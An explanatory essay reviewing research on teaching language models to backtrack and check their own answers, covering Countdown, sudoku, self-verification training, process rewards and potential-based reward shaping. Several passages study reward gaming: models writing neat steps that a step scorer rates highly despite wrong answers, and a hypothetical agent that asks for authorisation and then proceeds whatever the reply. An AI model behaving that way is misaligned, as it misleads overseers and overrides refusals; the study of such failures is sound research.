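Most of the text that models learn from gives the finished solution and leaves out the failed attempts. *Stream of Search (SoS)* (Gandhi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of including them, using Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. From 25, 30, 3 and 4, for example, a player can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. One small model learned from 500,000 direct solutions. Another learned from written records of search programs working on the same problems, including dead ends and returns to earlier states. Only about 57% of these searches reached the target, but the model trained on them solved 51.3% of new problems, compared with 25.7% for the model trained on direct solutions.

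The comparison favours the backtracking model, which can try many combinations in one answer while the direct model writes a single solution. Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, therefore gave both kinds of model the same amount of computation. The direct model used it to write many separate solutions, and a problem counted as solved if any of them was right. The direct model did better on Countdown, but the backtracking model did better on hard sudokus.

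The backtracking model copied the search program's weaknesses along with its method. On Countdown, it made many wrong turns on the problems where the program had made many, and larger versions did no better. It also wrote out every step. When the researchers left one step out of the search records, a model trained on the shortened records did about as well as the direct model, so the model could evidently do that step without writing it out.

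Qin and colleagues attribute the opposite result on sudoku mainly to the length of the solutions. A Countdown problem with four numbers takes three operations, so a solver that starts again loses little work. A hard sudoku has about 60 empty cells, and starting again means losing all the correct entries. Making separate attempts also requires a way to identify the right one. A program can check the answers instantly in both games, but much of the work people give to agents has no such test.

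Reinforcement learning then helped the backtracking model more than the direct model. After more training on the same Countdown problems, with a reward for correct answers, the backtracking model solved nearly 70% of the test problems, compared with 57% for the original search program. The direct model became much better at solving problems on the first attempt, but its attempts became so similar that extra attempts helped less.

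### Which part of an example matters

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) noticed that the same reinforcement learning on Countdown brought the small model Qwen-2.5-3B to about 60% accuracy but the similarly small Llama-3.2-3B to only 30%. Before this training, Qwen already checked its results and backtracked more often than Llama. The researchers therefore fine-tuned Llama on examples of checking, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. After the same reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned Llama matched Qwen.

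Examples with wrong final answers worked as well as examples with right ones, as long as they showed the habits. Examples of the same length filled with placeholder text left Llama at roughly 30% to 35%, so longer responses alone did not help. During reinforcement learning, the model trained on all four habits increasingly checked its work and backtracked, but set subgoals and worked backwards less often. Countdown suits checking unusually well because wrong attempts are common and comparing a result with the target takes almost no effort.

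Late in its training, Qwen stopped writing comments on its results, such as that 280 was too high, and just tried combinations until one worked. A count of these comments would have shown a decline in checking, although the model still identified a correct result when it reached one.

Too much backtracking in the training examples can lower a model's accuracy. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, wrote solutions with a set number of wrong turns, each followed by a return to the last sound position. They fine-tuned models on these solutions and then applied reinforcement learning. The table shows the final accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown, sudoku and Arc 1D, a puzzle in which the solver has to find the rule that changes one row of cells into another.

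| Wrong turns per example | Arc 1D | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.1% | 38.9% | 14.4% |
| 1 | 86.9% | 69.7% | 0.0% |
| 2 (sudoku: 5) | 86.1% | 60.8% | 28.9% |
| 3 (sudoku: 10) | 84.8% | 32.4% | 0.0% |

Cai and colleagues conclude that harder tasks need more backtracking. Three tasks are weak evidence for that rule, and the two zeros probably reflect unstable training, since a larger Qwen model scored 20.8% and 28.0% on sudoku with the same numbers of wrong turns. On Countdown, the model did worse with three wrong turns per example than with none. A model that imitates such examples learns to make the mistakes as well as to correct them.

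These experiments mostly trained and tested models on the same game, so they provide little evidence about transfer. The best evidence comes from another experiment by Gandhi and colleagues, who trained Llama on mathematical web pages selected and adapted to show the four habits. Llama's later progress on Countdown again matched Qwen's, although the web pages were not about the game. Cai and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on Countdown alone made a model better at geometry. But the model backtracked haphazardly during that training, often just retrying the whole calculation, so something other than backtracking may have transferred.

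### Learning the way back from a reward

*Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (Wei and Kim, 2026) proves that, in a simple maze, training only on correct solutions does not teach a model to backtrack. The maze has a fork with W branches. Each branch has K consecutive stages, and in each stage L parallel paths join two junctions. The model's choices do not depend on which branch holds the target, so it often enters the wrong one and has to come back through every stage. At the junction nearest the fork in each stage, one path leads towards the fork and L paths lead back into the dead end, so a model that chooses at random will usually turn round again.

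The shortest routes to the target never include a retreat, so a model trained on them makes these choices at random. Its expected time to find a target grows in proportion to W × Lᴷ, compared with W × K for a model trained by reinforcement learning. With three branches, five stages and five parallel paths, these expressions equal 9,375 and 15. They show how fast the times grow and are not exact numbers of moves.

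The reward in this proof combines an outcome reward with a length penalty. Length penalties tend to discourage checks in other settings, but this one is useful because an attempt ends only when the model reaches the target, so the model can save moves only by retreating faster.

Wei and Kim also prove that a second model can learn to backtrack efficiently by imitating the first model's routes, which include backtracking. The result fits the Countdown experiments, but the proof is about a maze model that chooses each move from its last move alone, which makes it much simpler than a real language model.

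### Training a model to judge its own answers

A solver has no reason to backtrack until it detects an error. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained models only to check their own answers. A model first answered mathematics problems, and a program marked each answer right or wrong. The model was then given a problem with one of its own answers and judged whether the answer was correct. It received a reward for a correct judgement and nothing for solving problems.

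Each batch contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so a model that approved everything would earn only half the available reward. Most checks pass in ordinary use, and if 95% of the answers in a batch were right, the same model would earn 95% of the reward.

The table compares this training with ordinary training on solving problems. It gives averages over six sets of mathematics problems.

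| Model | Accuracy, trained to solve | Accuracy, trained to judge | Tokens, trained to solve | Tokens, trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 20.2% | 21.7% | 1,604 | 1,227 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28.5% | 29.5% | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.9% | 38.4% | 4,458 | 1,152 |

On average, models trained only to judge were about as good at solving problems as models trained to solve them, and they wrote much less. However, they did worse on some tests. The 7-billion-parameter model trained to judge scored 59.7% on the AMC competition problems and 11.7% on AIME 2025, while the one trained to solve scored 65.3% and 18.1%.

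Chen and colleagues attribute the shorter solutions to better checking, which lets a model avoid redundant rechecks. A simpler explanation is that training to solve problems lengthened the other model's reasoning, while training to judge did not encourage longer solutions. Comparing the length of both models' solutions with that of the original model's would help to decide between these explanations.

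They also report that learning to solve problems does not teach a model to judge answers, which held for the two smaller models but not when the largest model judged solutions by a different model. In that case, training to solve raised accuracy from 64.5% to 68.8%, almost as much as training to judge, which raised it to 69.5%.

Judging an answer on request is also easier than checking it unprompted. To test whether models check solutions without being asked, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4.1 insert mistakes into partial solutions to 1,545 problems, then asked models to continue them. The model trained to judge recovered from the mistakes significantly more often than both the original model and the one trained to solve problems, which did only slightly better than the original. This is good evidence that training to judge changed what the model does when it isn't asked to check. The evidence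 covers only mathematics and models of up to 7 billion parameters, so it doesn't show whether such a model would also look for a missing authorisation.

Alternating between the two kinds of training gave the best average for the largest model, 40.3%, at the cost of extra computation.

### When a check is an empty ritual

How good does a check have to be? Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, answer this for a simplified solver that judges each step as it goes and tries again whenever it rejects one. Let μ be the probability that a proposed step is right, a the probability that the solver rejects a right step, and b the probability that it accepts a wrong one. The probability that an accepted step is right is then

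μ(1 − a) / [μ(1 − a) + (1 − μ)b]

Suppose 90% of proposed steps are right, and a check rejects 10% of the right steps and accepts half of the wrong ones. About 94% of accepted steps are then right. Over ten steps, the chance of a correct solution rises from 35% to 55%, even though the check misses half of the errors. If the check also rejects half of the right steps, only 90% of accepted steps are right, the same as without a check, so the solver spends time checking without becoming more accurate.

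The general condition for a gain is a + b < 1, which means that the check must reject wrong steps more often than right ones. This assumes no limit on how often the solver can retry. If tokens are limited, a check that barely meets the condition could still do harm.

Yu and colleagues then trained very small networks on multiplication and sudoku. They report that reinforcement learning with an outcome reward made the networks check often and improved their results on familiar problems, but did not reliably reduce their checking errors. Frequent checking is therefore poor evidence that a model has become better at checking. Training on labelled right and wrong steps, as Chen and colleagues do, at least rewards accurate checking.

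### Rewarding each step

A process reward could credit a check even when the answer would have been right without it, but only if the grader counts the check as a good step.

In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a model with half a billion parameters on school mathematics problems with worked solutions. Their process reward was the share of the model's steps that matched a calculation in the worked solution. The model answered 63.7% of test problems correctly when trained with this reward alone, compared with 53.8% with an outcome reward alone. When the two rewards were mixed, it scored 61.1% with 90% of the weight on the process reward and 49.3% with 10%.

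According to the paper's abstract, the process reward also produced more valid reasoning, but the paper's results show the opposite. On a sample of 45 questions, 22% of the solutions from the model trained with the process reward were free of contradictions and unsupported jumps, compared with 40% for the outcome reward and 60% for the mixture weighted towards steps. Solutions from the model trained with the process reward also differed most in length from the worked solutions. That model had learned to produce many correct calculations without joining them into an argument.

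This kind of reward could also discourage checks. A solution whose four steps all match the worked solution earns 1. If the model adds a check that isn't in the worked solution, four of the five steps match and the reward falls to 0.8.

Developers can train a separate model to score reasoning steps, which avoids the need for worked solutions. But the model being trained may learn to write steps that score well even when they are wrong. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) multiplied such step scores together and used the product as the only reward. On hard problems, the scores rose quickly while the share of correct answers stayed almost flat. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 14.2% on the MATH-500 problems, compared with 39.8% after ordinary training on correct answers. One of its solutions, to a problem about circles and squares, had neat numbered steps and received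 a high score despite a basic error and a wrong final answer. The gap was much smaller for a 7-billion-parameter model, which scored 61.0% instead of 61.7%.

Their remedy uses step scores only when every attempt at a problem fails, because an outcome reward then gives the model nothing to learn from. This raised the smaller model's MATH-500 score to 41.6% and the larger one's to 62.3%. The method doesn't encourage checking on easy problems, where every attempt succeeds, because it ignores the step scores in those cases.

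### Ranking correct solutions

Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Prioritizing the Best*, compared several rewards on a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. Besides accuracy, they measured how often an answer was both correct and supported by the model's reasoning. In one failure, the model gave the correct answer, 10, but its reasoning had led to −11.

| Reward in training | Correct | Correct and supported |
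|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 49.0% | 47.3% |
| Outcome only | 53.6% | 47.4% |
| Outcome plus step scores | 49.1% | 46.8% |
| Outcome plus a judge's score for each solution | 53.8% | 52.3% |
| Outcome plus a ranking of correct solutions | 55.9% | 54.7% |

The outcome reward made the model more accurate, but nearly all the gain came from answers that its reasoning did not support. Adding step scores kept such answers rare but removed the gain in accuracy. The researchers suggest that the model's solutions had become less like those the step scorer was trained on.

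In the most successful method, a judge model reads all the correct solutions to a question together and ranks them. Each correct solution then earns between 0.5 and 1.5 points depending on its rank, instead of the usual 1, while wrong answers still earn 0. For example, if one of four correct solutions is best, two tie and one is worst, they earn 1.5, 1, 1 and 0.5.

Ranking could therefore preserve a check on an easy question that every attempt answers correctly, but only if the judge ranks attempts that include the check higher. Jia and colleagues measured whether the reasoning supported the answer, not how often the model checked anything. Their judge also reads only text, so it can't tell whether the model looked at an image again or only wrote that it did. Like the added rewards for causal importance, ranking makes the written reasoning matter more without ensuring that the model checks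 it.

### When a reward for progress punishes a step back

Process rewards carry a further risk in detour problems, because a necessary step may look like a mistake when the grader sees that step on its own. In the river-crossing puzzle, the sixth crossing brings two people back, and the puzzle can't be solved without it.

Suppose a solver earns one point for each person who reaches the far bank. The 11-crossing solution earns 12 points, because six of the crossings take two people over. A solver who rows the same two cannibals back and forth for 11 crossings also earns 12, and can keep earning points forever. Deducting a point for each person who comes back would stop this, but the sixth crossing, which brings two people back, would then score −2, the lowest score of any crossing in the solution. Training that credits each crossing only with its own score would make the sixth less likely.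 A solver that could stop at any time might learn to stop just before it, with four people across.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 how to add rewards for progress without changing which strategy is best. Their method, potential-based shaping, assigns each position a number Φ, called its potential. Each move then earns, on top of the ordinary reward,

γΦ(position after the move) − Φ(position before it)

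where γ is the factor by which the solver discounts later rewards. With γ = 1, the potentials of all the positions in between cancel along any route, leaving the potential of the last position minus that of the first. If Φ is the number of people across, the solution earns

2 − 1 + 2 − 1 + 2 − 2 + 2 − 1 + 2 − 1 + 2 = 6

A longer solution also earns 6, so rowing back and forth earns nothing extra. But an attempt that stopped with four people across would still keep 4 points, so the training program sets the potential to zero whenever an attempt ends, whether or not the puzzle is solved. The table assumes an ordinary reward of 1 for solving the puzzle.

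| Attempt | Points for arrivals only | Ordinary reward plus shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Solves the puzzle in 11 crossings | 12 | 1 |
| Stops after five crossings | 6 | 0 |
| Rows two cannibals to and fro for 11 crossings | 12 | 0 |

The sixth crossing still has an immediate score of −2, so the method works only if training credits a move with later rewards as well as its own. When Agrawal and colleagues use step scores, they similarly credit each step with the sum of its own score and all later ones. They point out that an uncertain step may lead to a correct solution, while one that looks good may not. But their scores are not differences in potential, so the 1999 guarantee does not cover them. Ordinary GRPO gives each attempt a single score, so shaping would have no effect there, because shaping adds the same total to every attempt at a problem.

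Shaping would help more if Φ were minus the number of crossings still needed. The sixth crossing would then score +1, but calculating this Φ requires already knowing the solution. For a mathematical proof or an office task, developers would have to estimate how close each state is to success. Shaping also gives no lasting credit for checks, because any gain in potential from a completed check would cancel by the end of the attempt. The ordinary reward would still have to depend on the check.

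### Rewarding the procedure itself

Elkoussy and Perez made the reward depend directly on required steps. Their compliance score, which they also used to measure agents, is the weighted share of procedural rules that a log of tool calls satisfies. They trained Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters, on 300 examples with the reward

0.5 × compliance + 0.25 × correct answer + 0.25 × similarity to a reference log

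An attempt that followed most of the procedure could therefore receive partial credit even if its answer was wrong. The table shows the model's results before and after training.

| Test tasks | Compliance before | Compliance after | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar procedures, new values | 0.56 | 0.85 | 4.8% | 67.5% |
| Familiar procedures, new tool names | 0.65 | 0.77 | 23.1% | 61.5% |
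| Two procedures absent from training | 0.63 | 0.80 | 7.7% | 46.2% |
| Full benchmark | 0.56 | 0.78 | 13.4% | 57.2% |

The second and third rows cover only 39 tasks each, but the gains are too large to be chance. These gains are evidence against the prediction that practice transfers narrowly, at least among artificial procedures built from similar parts. Even among these procedures, the trained model still got nothing right on tasks that combined nested loops with branches.

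The results are weaker evidence about skipped checks. On the full benchmark, the untrained model averaged 50.5 tool calls per task and the trained model 9.1, so the original problem was largely aimless repetition. The final answer also depended on the tools' results, so a reward for correct answers alone might have taught the model to use the tools properly. The comparison with the untrained model does not show how much the compliance reward contributed. A stronger test would be to train two copies of the model, one with the compliance reward and one without, on procedures that include a check that nearly always passes.

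An agent rewarded for making the right tool calls could easily learn to ask for authorisation and then go ahead whatever the reply. Rules about what may follow each reply can prevent this by forbidding the action after a refusal. But people have to write those rules for each real procedure, and the reward does not cover any check they forget.
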